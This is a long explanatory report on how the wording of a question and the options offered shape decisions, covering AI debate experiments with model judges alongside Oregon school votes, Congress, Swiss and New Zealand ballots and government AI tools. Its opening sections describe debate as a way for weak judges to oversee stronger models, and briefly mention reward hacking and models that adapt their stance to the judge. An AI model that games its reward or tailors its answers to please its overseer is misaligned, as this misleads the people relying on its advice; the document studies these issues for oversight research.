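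The debaters were nonetheless more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 separately compared their arguments, it rated those against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The reason for this contradiction is unclear, but an official who compares the arguments side by side for quality may prefer a different side from one who follows the whole debate. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing.

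The judge also tended to pick the same stance on a question regardless of who argued for it. Agreement was 78% across consultancies, 86% across debates in turns and 85% across debates with simultaneous speeches. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs decided many of the verdicts, though one stance may also simply have been easier to defend. Changing the debaters affected the outcome much less than one might expect from a contest of arguments, so much of the outcome must have depended on the question and the judge. A human official might be easier or harder to persuade.

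### When an advisor chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues introduced the comparison between assigned and open debate that later researchers have built on. They used language models as judges on nine existing sets of questions, including reading, mathematics, science and questions about images. Each question had two answers, one of them right. On every type of task, judges were more accurate after assigned debates than after consultancy. Judges also did clearly better with debate than when answering alone if only the debaters could see the source text, but the results on other questions were mixed.

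In the open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defended the answer it preferred, and the other had to defend the remaining answer. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, a single advisor argued for its preferred answer. The advisors preferred the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden source text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

When the advisor was wrong, the judge was much more likely to notice in an open debate than in an open consultancy. When the advisor was right, the judge did somewhat worse in the debate, because the opponent sometimes talked the judge out of the right answer. Since the advisors were usually right, these effects roughly cancelled out on most tasks for the strongest judge, and consultancy did better when the source text was hidden. An official who always agreed with an advisor that is right 84% of the time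 would also be right 84% of the time. An opponent is most useful in the other 16% of cases, but the official can't identify them beforehand.

For this test, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned debates and identified which debater happened to be defending the model's own answer. This shows how little control over the framing the protagonist gains by choosing a side. Both answers get an advocate whichever one the protagonist prefers, so the judge reads the same arguments for the same two options. If a council debates whether to build a reservoir, an advisor that can choose its side can argue for "yes" or "no", but it cannot add higher water prices as an option. The choice matters mainly if the judge treats it as a recommendation, or if the advisor argues better for its own view.

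The shortcut also missed an effect of letting the protagonist choose its answer, because the preferred answer came from a separate test in which the protagonist wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that some models would have chosen differently if they had known who would judge them.

Kenton and colleagues proposed testing a freer version of debate, in which both debaters may defend the same answer. This would give the advisors real power over the options, because an answer that neither of them chose would have no advocate. Assigning the positions guarantees an advocate for every option on the staff's list, but it may put one side at a disadvantage. If a council uses two copies of the same model, one copy must usually argue against its own belief, and Carro and colleagues found such debaters less persuasive.

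### When an advisor writes the answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the advisors more of the setter's work. They took 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from existing collections. One model, the proposer, wrote its own solution. Another, the critic, decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers checked the solution against hidden tests or a hidden solution. The judge was not guaranteed to see a correct answer, and the proposers working alone solved only 61% to 74% of the problems.

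Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, scoring 7 to 16 percentage points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped when the critic could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, the researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis.

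A second round of speeches made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a possible exception. Researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge did better with a second speech and better still with a third, but a normal judge gained nothing from the third. An official who doesn't understand the subject well may therefore need a longer debate than these averages suggest, although the judge in this experiment was an artificially weakened model.

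In the water case, this format would let the staff ask, "What should the city do about water?" But if the proposer suggested the reservoir, the critic could only agree or disagree, so a successful objection would leave the city with the fallback. In the original design by Irving and colleagues, the rival could propose higher prices instead.

| Design | Who writes the question | Who supplies the answers | Who decides what each advisor defends |
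|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate | setter | setter | setter |
| Open debate as Kenton and colleagues tested it | setter | setter | one advisor, and the other takes the remaining answer |
| Proposer and critic | setter | proposer | proposer and critic |
| Irving and colleagues' original proposal | setter | both advisors | each advisor |

The first column is the same in every row because even the most open of these designs lets someone other than the advisors decide whether the city has a problem with its water supply, its prices or its leaking pipes. An advisor can dispute this in its speeches, but the score depends on the answer to the question as written. The advisors' own limitations also matter more further down the table. If both tend to think of reservoirs, as the experiments on similar answers from different models suggest they might, letting them choose the options will not produce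 many different ones.

The experiments support open answers most strongly where outsiders can check them, as they can with a computer program. They provide much less evidence about whether an advisor with a free choice would put the right policies before a council. To assess that, the judge would have to compare the advisors' proposals with the policies they left out, and none of these studies measured the omissions.

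### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave judges the same policy problem under several resolutions and measured how the verdict changed, and none had officials or legislators choose between policies without an answer key. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recruited members of the public online, and most of the other judges were students, paid annotators or language models. The 2025 experiment with moral and opinion questions had no answer key, but a model judged it, and the researchers had already excluded the questions whose answers changed with the wording.

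The missing experiment could use the city's water problem. Every official would get the same file of evidence about the same city, and a random draw would decide which question they saw:

- Should the city build a reservoir?
- Should the city borrow to flood the upper valley?
- Should the city build a reservoir or raise the price of water?
- What should the city do about water?

Half of the officials would read a debate between two AI advisors before deciding, and the other half would decide from the file alone. Without the second group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the debate had reduced the effect of the question's wording. They would also need several debates for each question, so that they didn't mistake the effect of one unusually good speech for an effect of the wording.

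A "no" to the reservoir and a vote for higher prices answer different questions, even if the same person would give both, so comparing the verdicts directly wouldn't be enough. Each official should therefore finish by ranking all four of the original options (prices, rationing, the reservoir and delay) and adding any others that come to mind. The researchers could then compare the policy that the verdict would put into effect with the one that the official ranked first. If the two match less often under one question than another, that question has made officials less likely to get the policy they wanted most. If the rankings themselves differ between the groups, the question has changed what the officials want, which is harder to call a mistake.

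The first two questions would show whether an opposing advisor cancels out the effect of slanted wording. The experiments on opposing descriptions suggest it might, if the opponent has a strong argument. Comparing the first question with the third would show how support for higher prices changes when an advisor argues for them. The open question would show whether the advisors propose higher prices without being told to.

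An experiment like this needs more people than most of the studies above. Suppose the researchers compare only the first two questions, with and without a debate, and want an 80% chance of detecting that debate narrows the gap between them by 20 percentage points. They would need roughly 190 judgements in each of the four groups, or 760 in total. If each official judged four policy problems instead of one, each under a randomly chosen wording, about 190 officials would be enough, or somewhat more, since one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Recruiting that many busy officials would be difficult, but Sheffer and colleagues got sitting politicians in three countries to complete decision tasks.

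An easier first step would be to use the 155 questions that Carro and colleagues set aside because at least one model changed its stance when the wording changed. Researchers could hold a debate on each question in both the original wording and the paraphrase, with the same debaters, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. They would also have to repeat some debates with identical wording to find out how often the verdict changes anyway.

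## Evidence from legislatures, ballots and governments that use AI

No researcher has yet put the same policy problem to officials under several different questions, but Oregon voters faced something similar in the 1970s. The state's school districts put their budgets to a vote, and the fallback if voters rejected a budget differed between districts. Economists could therefore compare the budgets school officials proposed where rejection would do little harm with those they proposed where it would be disastrous.

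### School budgets in Oregon

In Oregon's school elections, school officials wrote the spending proposal, and the state constitution determined how much a district could spend if voters rejected it. Many districts couldn't run their schools on that amount, and a few closed them for several months after losing a vote. These conditions almost exactly match Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which voters choose between one proposal and a fixed fallback. They studied the Oregon elections for years.

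In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how much voters in each district would want to spend, based on family income, pupils per family and what an extra dollar of school spending would cost a household, then tested whether the fallback explained any of the remaining differences. Districts whose fallback was just below about $211 per student proposed budgets 14.3% higher than similar districts just above that line. They interpret $211 as roughly the amount a district needed to keep its schools open, so below it officials could present voters with a choice between the proposed budget and closed schools.

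With only 111 districts, the estimate is rough, and its margin of error runs from about 4% to 25%. The pattern above the line also fits poorly with the simplest version of the model, in which officials ask for less when the fallback is better. In Oregon, a fallback 10% higher went with a proposal about 2% higher. Romer and Rosenthal had already noted that unpredictable turnout makes the direction of this effect uncertain, but the pattern means that the evidence for the setter's power comes mainly from districts where a "no" vote threatened the schools themselves. Staff may therefore have less power over a council whose fallback is a year's delay on a reservoir than over one whose pipes will fail by the summer.

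Voters also made a mistake that a debate might have corrected. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, but Ladha and colleagues found that voters acted as if this money didn't exist. As a result, state aid raised proposed spending by about 30% and did not reduce local taxes. Voters who overlooked the aid also thought the fallback was worse than it was. If they had known about the aid, nearly every district would have been above the $211 line. Romer and Rosenthal's original model assumes fully informed voters, whom no debate could help, but an opposing advisor with a reason to mention the state aid could have helped Oregon's voters.

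Officials could hold another vote if the first one failed. This gained very little for voters willing to hold out for a smaller budget, though it should have helped them.

| Vote | Districts voting | Districts that approved | Average proposal per student | The same districts' previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | $957 | none |
| Second | 42 | 25 | $973 | $985 |
| Third | 17 | 13 | $949 | $953 |

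The last four districts passed their budgets on the fourth attempt. After losing the first vote, 16 of the 42 districts proposed the same budget again, and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suspect that officials expected more supporters to vote once closure became a real possibility. They cite a Michigan school district where an identical budget passed on the second attempt, apparently because more women with school-age children voted.

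The right to reject a proposal is therefore less useful when the same office writes every replacement. If a council rejects the staff's resolution on the reservoir and the staff then propose one that is 1% cheaper, the council has gained about as little as Oregon's voters did.

A change in the law provides a better test than a comparison between districts, since a district with a low fallback may differ from its neighbours in ways nobody measured. Until 1987 the fallback in Oregon was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The officials still had sole control of the proposal, so a council that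 can't take that control away from its staff may be able to weaken it by choosing a tolerable fallback.

### Setters who want something else

The setter's power matters only if the setter's aims differ from the voters'. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) studied 544 school districts in New York State in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* and found that large districts seemed to seek the biggest budget they could get, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the middle voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* describes how large districts in Oregon used low fallback budgets and the implied threat of closure in votes from 1981 to 1986 to get more money than voters wanted to spend. Officials in small districts may meet voters too often to try this, or they may want the same things as the voters.

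Setters and voters can disagree about what to fund as well as how much to spend. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) collected 7,511 votes on borrowing for school buildings in eight American states and used the text of each ballot question to work out what the money was for. They estimate that voters prefer extra capacity, such as more classrooms, while school districts prefer upgrades, such as athletic facilities. These are early results from a model they are still developing, and they infer the preferences from how people voted on what districts chose to propose.

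In one of their examples, the Fremont Union High School District in California asked voters in 2022 to approve, in a single question, $275 million for classrooms, science labs, arts and technology facilities, ventilation, earthquake safety and the repair of sites and buildings. The question needed 55% of the vote and got 55.7%. A voter who cared only about earthquake safety had to approve the whole list or vote against the safety work, and the result doesn't show which items would have passed alone.

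### Bills that never reach the floor

Leaders in a legislature can prevent a vote from happening. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that leaders of the majority party in the US House of Representatives use their control of the schedule mainly to block bills that would divide their party. They count how often a party gets "rolled", meaning that most of its members vote against a bill and it passes anyway. Since the 1890s, the minority party has been rolled regularly and the majority party hardly ever.

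Suppose, for example, that the five members of a council want to charge 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pence for a unit of water, and the three who want the highest prices form the ruling group. The current price is 35. In an open vote, 30 would beat 35, because the members who want 10, 20 and 30 all prefer it. But two of the three members of the ruling group would rather keep 35, so the group's leaders don't schedule the vote and the price stays at 35. This council has no majority cycle, since 30 would beat every other price. Unlike the agenda setters in McKelvey's theorem, the leaders can't choose any outcome they like, but they can keep the current price.

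The counts can't prove that leaders block bills in this way. The median member of the House usually belongs to the majority party, so most bills that can pass will suit that party even if its leaders schedule everything. Blocked bills also leave no votes to count. The leaders' control over amendments is easier to see. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) describes how recorded votes on amendments multiplied after the House changed its rules in the early 1970s, peaked in 1977–78 and then declined somewhat. From the 1980s, majority leaders relied increasingly on special rules that restrict which amendments members may offer.

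### The Powell amendment

The best-known claim that someone exploited a majority cycle in a real legislature concerns a bill in 1956 to give federal money to the states for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to states that kept their schools segregated. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the bill. The political scientist William Riker argued that a majority had wanted the original bill and that the amendment killed it. Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) gives a simple version of his account, in which the House had three blocs. Their rankings would have been roughly these:

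| Bloc | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | aid with the amendment | aid without it | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | aid without the amendment | no bill | aid with it |
| Republicans | no bill | aid with the amendment | aid without it |

If no bloc had a majority alone, any two could outvote the third. The amended bill would beat the original, passing no bill would beat the amended bill, and the original would beat passing no bill. This is the same kind of cycle as in the water council. The northern Democrats could have avoided their worst outcome by voting against the amendment, but most of them supported it.

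Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that the account is hard to verify because an amendment kills a bill only if the bill would have passed without it, and the House never voted on the unamended bill. Most of Riker's critics have questioned whether enough southern Democrats supported the original. However, researchers led by Lawrence Evans found the "whip counts", in which party leaders had asked members beforehand how they would vote. Enough southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. Telling a party leader that one is leaning towards a bill is easier than voting for it, so the counts are weaker evidence than a vote would have been, but they are much better than a guess made decades later.

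Gerry Mackie disputes a different step. Riker eventually explained the northern Democrats' behaviour by saying they couldn't justify a vote against desegregation to their constituents, however good the strategic reason. But Mackie (2003) notes in *Assuming irrational actors* that when the same issues came up again in 1957, the same legislators did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment. It's hard to see why their constituents would have prevented this in 1956 but not a year later.

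The two findings are compatible, because the whip counts concern whether the original bill would have passed and the 1957 votes concern why its supporters let it fail. One could reply to Mackie that members found a strategic vote easier to explain after everyone had watched the 1956 bill collapse. In that case the cycle would be real, but the tactic would be hard to repeat. A council that lost a popular policy to a clever amendment would presumably also be more careful if the same issue came up again and its members remembered what had happened.

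Mackie argues more broadly in *Democracy Defended*, the book that contains this chapter, that documented cycles are rare. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's search gives this view some support. They examined every recorded vote in the House from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that failed on final passage. The House had amended only 26 of these by recorded vote. They then checked whether the amendment had introduced a second issue and split members along new lines, and read about the history of the remaining cases. Five, including Powell's, looked like true killer amendments.

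This is a small number for half a century, but killer amendments are only one possible sign of a cycle, which can exist without anyone exploiting it. Leaders who foresee a killer amendment can also keep the bill off the floor or forbid the amendment, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that their data would miss such cases. Some of the apparent calm in the House may therefore result from agenda control.

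The history of federal school aid shows that an agenda setter can control the outcome without a cycle. According to The New York Review of Books, a standing committee of the House regularly buried school aid bills in the 1940s, sometimes by a single vote. Amendments and manoeuvres killed them on the floor in the 1950s, and the Committee on Rules later blocked them twice. The article's view that a minority kept school aid from the country is as hard to check as Riker's claim about 1956. Even so, in the 1940s a few committee members decided the matter for the whole House by keeping the bills from a vote. This took much less skill than Riker's story requires, and no knowledge of how the other members ranked the options.

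The evidence is therefore much stronger for controlling which options are offered than for controlling the order of votes. Agenda setters seem rarely, if ever, to find a cycle and steer a legislature through it. They routinely leave an option off the list or offer it only against a bad fallback, and this works on a single official as well as on a legislature. The water council's staff would probably influence the decision more by dropping higher prices from the resolution than by putting four options in a strategic order.

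### Different models, different issues

Governments have begun to use AI systems for work that comes before a vote, such as reading documents and summarising what people want. If two systems read the same document differently, the choice of system can affect what officials think the issue is. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with commercial language models.

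In the study, each model used the same detailed checklist and form of prompt to score policy documents on five dimensions: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. The study drew on 91 model policies and rubrics that experts had helped to shape, then tested the results on 883 more AI governance documents.

Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, reduced nearly two thirds of the documents to one dominant category. It typically gave more than 70% of the weight to a single dimension, and over a third of the time more than 80%. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several aims in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok and often gave a score of zero to dimensions they treated as irrelevant.

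One of the documents was a rule from the Biden administration, since revoked, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the policy was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a matter of national security. Their answers differed only when they were given the checklist. ChatGPT and Claude then also picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

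Carvão and colleagues don't claim that any model has a permanent worldview, because its answers can change with the prompt, the settings and each update. They can't say whether the differences come from training data, later tuning, product design or ordinary variation between runs, and they think it is probably a mixture. They argue that the pattern is systematic because it held in both sets of documents. That is a good argument against chance, but a weaker one against the influence of the prompt, since every document came with the same kind of prompt. A different checklist might have brought the models closer together or pushed them further apart.

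A wider spread of scores isn't always better. Some policies have one main purpose, and a model that found five aims in every bill wouldn't be useful. But the revoked rule's text did include safeguards, and Grok's reading left them out.

Suppose the water council's staff ask a model to divide 100 points among the aims of a long report on the city's supply, and the advisors then debate every aim that gets at least 20. One model might give 75 points to security of supply, 10 to cost, 10 to fairness and 5 to the environment, while another might give them 40, 25, 20 and 15. The advisors would debate only security under the first model's scores, but security, cost and fairness under the second's, even though the staff had applied the same rule to the same report.

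### Where officials already use AI

The closest real example is from 2025, when British officials used Consult, an AI tool the government had built, to review more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on reforming the water industry. According to the government, Consult sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*).

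Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half for each response, so the experts can't have reread them all. If they spent a minute on each response they did read, they would have covered 1,320, or 2.6% of the total. If 100 people had suggested an unusual policy that the tool had no theme for, a random sample of that size would contain two or three of them, and a busy reader might reasonably file these under "other". Checks like this are better at finding responses in the wrong theme than at finding missing themes. The older method had a similar problem, since tired civil servants reading thousands of letters also overlook things.

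Other governments use AI at other stages. Stokel-Walker describes the first four of the uses below, and the two American ones come from McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

| Where | What officials or legislators use AI for | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | grouping similar amendments and flagging possible filibusters | which amendments staff treat as separate proposals |
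| Italian Chamber of Deputies | summarising committee amendments and checking drafting standards | how members first read an amendment |
| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies | analysing and classifying legislative material | which bills staff see as related |
| New Zealand's law drafting office | a trial of first drafts of notes that explain each clause | the description of a law whose text already exists |
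| Virginia's state agencies | scanning regulations for ones to streamline | which rules officials consider changing |
| A legislator in Vermont | summaries, research and ideas for bills | which proposals reach the legislature |

The last column is a judgement about what these uses make possible, which nobody seems to have measured. Drafting notes on a finished bill gives the least room to shape the issue, though the framing experiments suggest that even a description can matter. Grouping amendments gives more room. For example, opponents of the reservoir might file 300 amendments, each lowering the dam by another centimetre, while one member sincerely proposes halving its height in nearly identical words. Software that groups amendments by their text might put hers with the other 300, and staff might then treat them all as a delaying tactic. In Italy, staff still make that decision, and the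 tool is meant to help them compare the substance of amendments faster than by hand.

In Virginia, a person set the question for the AI system. In July 2025, Glenn Youngkin, then the governor, ordered agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies as part of a plan to cut regulation by a third. The software looks for rules that the state could streamline. Even if it does this well, it won't identify rules that the state ought to strengthen. An official could easily mistake the results for a neutral survey of the state's regulations.

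Vermont legislator Monique Priestley's use of language models is the clearest case of AI putting a proposal on the agenda. She used them to examine how other states protect the personal data they hold, which drew her attention to a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's. AI added an option, and a person with expertise looked at the idea before it reached a vote.

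Priestley told McQue that she worries about legislators who ask a chatbot to help them build a case for something they already support, because the answers may lean their way. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that because models learn from existing laws, legislators who rely on them may find it harder to depart from past practice. Both concerns match the experiments on flattery and on models that give similar answers. Priestley's own bill is an example of what Calo describes, since it copies another state. That may be sensible for data protection, but a city with an unusual water problem would have more reason to worry about following past practice.

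AI can also give outsiders some influence over the agenda. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool for finding mistakes in legislation, and it flagged a flaw that had let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check its bills. But anyone can now also use AI to generate thousands of plausible responses to a consultation. If officials rank themes by the number of responses, a firm that wants a reservoir could move it up the list without persuading any residents, even if a tool like Consult counted the responses accurately.

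Stokel-Walker's February 2026 survey includes no government that has had AI advisors argue against each other before officials, and none of the American uses above involved such a debate. A survey by one journalist could have missed a small trial, but there is no documented case to show how officials would behave. Governments have adopted software for the preceding step, where it sorts submissions, groups proposals and suggests what the issues are. If the British officials had wanted two AI advisors to debate the future of the water industry, Consult's list of themes would have been the obvious place to look for a resolution.

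## Rules for writing the question and who answers for it

A council that took a theme from Consult's list would still need someone to turn it into a resolution. Debates between AI advisors have no established rules for that step, but referendums and school debating competitions have had such rules for decades, and several of those rules have a track record.

### Testing the wording

In the United Kingdom, the elections regulator examines a referendum question while Parliament can still change it. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the regulator to publish any views on the question's "intelligibility" as soon as it reasonably can after the bill reaches Parliament.

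The 2015 bill for a referendum on the European Union asked voters to answer "Yes" or "No" to "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Electoral Commission (2015) hired a research agency to run five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones, and it also consulted campaigners, academics and experts in plain language. People understood the question easily, but some thought it biased because it named only one of the two outcomes and gave "Yes" to the status quo. The Electoral Commission didn't think the question significantly leading, but it worried that people who saw it as biased might not accept the result, especially if the country voted to stay. It therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing "Yes" and "No" with answers that stated each outcome, and the government agreed.

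Interviews can show why people distrust a question, but they can't measure how many votes the wording changes. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes how ICM and ComRes had tried to measure this by giving each half of a sample a different wording. With wording close to the final version, the lead for staying in the EU was 10 points instead of 18 in ICM's poll, and 18 instead of 27 in ComRes's.

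Leave won in 2016 by just under four points, less than half the shift in those polls. The polls suggest that a wording the regulator considered only slightly leading could matter in a close vote. They don't show that the old question would have kept Britain in the EU, because half-samples have large margins of error, and Number Cruncher Politics warned that the effect might differ once people started paying attention to the issue.

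The objection to yes-or-no questions may not apply to all of them. Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* points out that the testers heard no such worries about "Should Scotland be an independent country?", the 2014 referendum question. The word "remain" might have caused the worries. However, the regulator's earlier research on the European question, quoted in LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament*, found some perceived bias in every yes-or-no version that made clear Britain was already a member.

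Testing can also show that a question is confusing. When the regulator tested a question for a referendum in Wales, even some people who already knew something about the subject were confused after reading it, according to Local Government Lawyer. The regulator had ten weeks for the test. A council can't spend that long on every resolution, but a dozen short interviews with residents would probably catch the worst problems.

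This rule constrains only the wording. In September 2015, Rose presented figures in *Turning Public Opinion into a Referendum Question* (2015) showing that 38% of people called the EU a good thing, 26% a bad thing and 29% neither. Rose argued that a yes-or-no ballot squeezes the group in the middle, and so does a remain-or-leave ballot. The regulator could improve the question in the bill, but it had no legal duty to ask whether voters should have a third choice. Similarly, someone testing "Should the city build a reservoir?" might add the cost and the upper valley to the question and still have no reason to mention the price of water.

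### More than two options and a tie-break

Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a vote on a constitutional change through a popular initiative, and parliament may put its own counter-proposal beside it. Bochsler (2010) explains in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* that before 1987, each voter could support only one of the two reforms or the status quo, and a reform needed an absolute majority to pass. If 35% had backed the initiative, 30% the counter-proposal and 35% the status quo, nearly two thirds of voters would have wanted a change, but neither reform would have passed. Initiative committees often withdrew their proposals to avoid this.

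Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, voters now answer three questions: whether they prefer the initiative to the current law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to the current law, and which of the two they would choose if both passed. A separate majority decides each question, and the third counts only if both reforms pass.

The Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* describes a March 2026 vote that used this ballot, on protecting cash in the constitution. The initiative failed with 45.6%, while more than 73% backed the counter-proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026). These shares add up to about 119%, so at least 19% of voters must have approved both reforms. Under the old rule they would have had to pick one. The tie-break would also have favoured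 the counter-proposal, with 62.6% according to Šedová's *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (2026), but it had no effect because the initiative had failed.

gfs.bern's post-vote survey, *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation*, found broad agreement that there was a problem with cash. If the cash initiative had been alone on the ballot, its failure could easily have looked like indifference to the issue. A council that hears a debate only about the reservoir runs the same risk, since a "no" might mean that members dislike reservoirs or that they see no shortage.

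Since 1993 the canton of Bern has gone further and let outsiders add an option. A committee that gathers 10,000 signatures, in a canton of about 700,000 voters, can put its own version of a law on the ballot next to the cantonal parliament's. In 2004 this produced a real majority cycle. Parliament wanted to replace automatic pay rises for state employees with performance-based ones, and a committee proposed to go half as far.

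| Comparison | Winner | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's reform or the old system | parliament's reform | 51.6% |
| The committee's version or the old system | the old system | 50.6% |
| Parliament's reform or the committee's version | the committee's version | 51.1% |

Parliament's reform became law because it was the only reform to beat the old system. Under the usual amendment procedure, the same ballots would have kept the old system. Voters would have chosen between the two reforms first, and the committee's version would have won that vote and then lost to the old system.

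Bochsler thinks strategic voting probably caused the cycle. The half-way reform was a compromise, so people on either side should have ranked it second. But the right-wing parties, which wanted performance pay, advised their supporters to prefer the old system to the compromise, apparently to eliminate a rival to their own proposal. The compromise lost to the old system by fewer than 2,700 votes.

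With this kind of ballot, the water council would compare prices, rationing and the reservoir with delay, one at a time. Prices and rationing would pass, the reservoir would fail, and rationing would win the tie-break by two votes to one. The staff couldn't change the result by reordering the questions, because members would answer all of them on one ballot. If the staff left rationing out, though, higher prices would win. If Costa pretended to prefer the reservoir to delay, all three proposals would pass and each would win one tie-break. Bern settles such cases by adding up the votes in the tie-breaks, but here each proposal would have three votes.

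A right to add options also helps some people more than others. According to Swissinfo, organised groups increasingly launch Switzerland's federal initiatives, and voters have accepted 26 of the 229 they have decided on since 1891. A council that accepted rival options on petition would probably hear from the construction firm before hearing from the households that would rather pay more for water.

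### Voting in two stages

New Zealand used two votes to decide how to elect its parliament. In September 1992 voters said whether they wanted to keep the first-past-the-post system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Whatever they answered, they could also choose among four replacements. The result was advisory, but the government had promised a binding vote if a majority wanted change.

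In *New Zealanders Choose PR*, the political scientist Jack Nagel regards the referendum's format as an attempt to divide the reformers. Leaders of the governing National Party opposed mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), in which each party's share of seats follows its share of the vote. They could have held an early vote between MMP and the existing system. Instead, they added three other reforms to the ballot. But the main reform group stayed united. According to the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, 84.7% voted for change and 70.5% chose MMP from the four reforms. Adding options can therefore be a tactic as well as a safeguard, but the tactic works only if the majority disagrees about which option it wants.

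Bundling the reform with an unpopular change came closer to working. A commission had recommended enlarging parliament from 99 members to 120 under any voting system, but the law for the binding 1993 vote attached the increase only to MMP. Opponents could therefore present MMP as a vote for more politicians, an idea many people disliked. MMP won with 53.9%. Nobody can say how many votes it lost because of the extra members, since Nagel reports that its opponents also outspent the reformers by at least eight to one.

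Another feature of the 1993 vote would suit a council. *The 1993 referendum* explains that Parliament had already passed a complete law to introduce MMP, which would take effect automatically if voters chose it. Nobody could reinterpret the result afterwards. If a council votes for "higher prices" after a debate and the staff then decide how much higher, the most important choice comes after the vote.

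### Letting debaters attack the resolution

American high-school policy debate uses one resolution nationwide each year. The University Interscholastic League's *2026-27 CX Debate Topic* gives the 2026–27 resolution as "The United States federal government should establish national health insurance in the United States". According to the NFHS, the national body for school activities, 68 people from 21 states drafted five possible topics, 35 organisations ranked them, and the top two went to a final ballot. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Inside the 2026-2027 NFHS Policy Topic Writing Process* describes sessions in which drafters had to defend their wording and anyone present could question them about their choices.

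Debaters can then challenge the question during the debate itself. The National Association for Urban Debate Leagues' *Coaching the Negative* (2019) explains that organisers write policy resolutions broadly so that many plans fit. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan, and the negative team has several ways to respond besides attacking its merits. The textbook *Finding Your Voice* gives a chapter each to three of them:

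- Topicality is the argument that the plan doesn't fall under the resolution.
- A counterplan is a rival policy that the negative team proposes.
- A kritik attacks the assumptions or values behind the other side's case.

In the water debate, the advisor against the reservoir could offer higher prices as a counterplan. This would restore an option the staff had left out, provided that the two plans compete. According to DebateUS's *Policy Debate Terminology*, the negative team must show that its counterplan is better than the plan, and also better than the plan combined with all or part of the counterplan. If the city would do best to build the reservoir and raise prices too, the counterplan is no reason to reject the reservoir. The test stops an advisor from winning with a good idea that has nothing to do with the question.

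A kritik could affect the contested claims. For example, an advisor might argue that the whole briefing treats cheap water as a right and ignores what the upper valley's residents would lose. Of the rules considered here, only the one allowing debaters' challenges can affect the wording, the options and the contested claims after the debate has begun.

In a school debate, the judge picks a winner and nobody enacts either plan, but a council debate leads to a vote. If the council can vote only on the reservoir, the city still faces a delay even when a counterplan wins the debate. The rule needs an extra clause, for example that a winning counterplan goes to its own vote at the next meeting.

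Competitive debaters also often propose a counterplan conditionally, meaning they may drop it and defend the status quo if it starts to lose. In the design by Irving and colleagues, an agent that changes its answer loses. A council might prefer that stricter rule, because otherwise an advisor could propose higher prices to discredit the reservoir and then drop the proposal before anyone had examined it.

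Allowing challenges also has a drawback, because an advisor that can win by disputing the resolution may do so even when the resolution is fair, which leaves less time to debate the reservoir. Carro and colleagues found that some models adapt to what they know of the judge, so an advisor facing a manager who distrusts the staff might well attack the staff's wording. One solution would be a short hearing before the debate where advisors must raise any objections to the question and receive a written decision on each.

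### Swapping sides to check the balance

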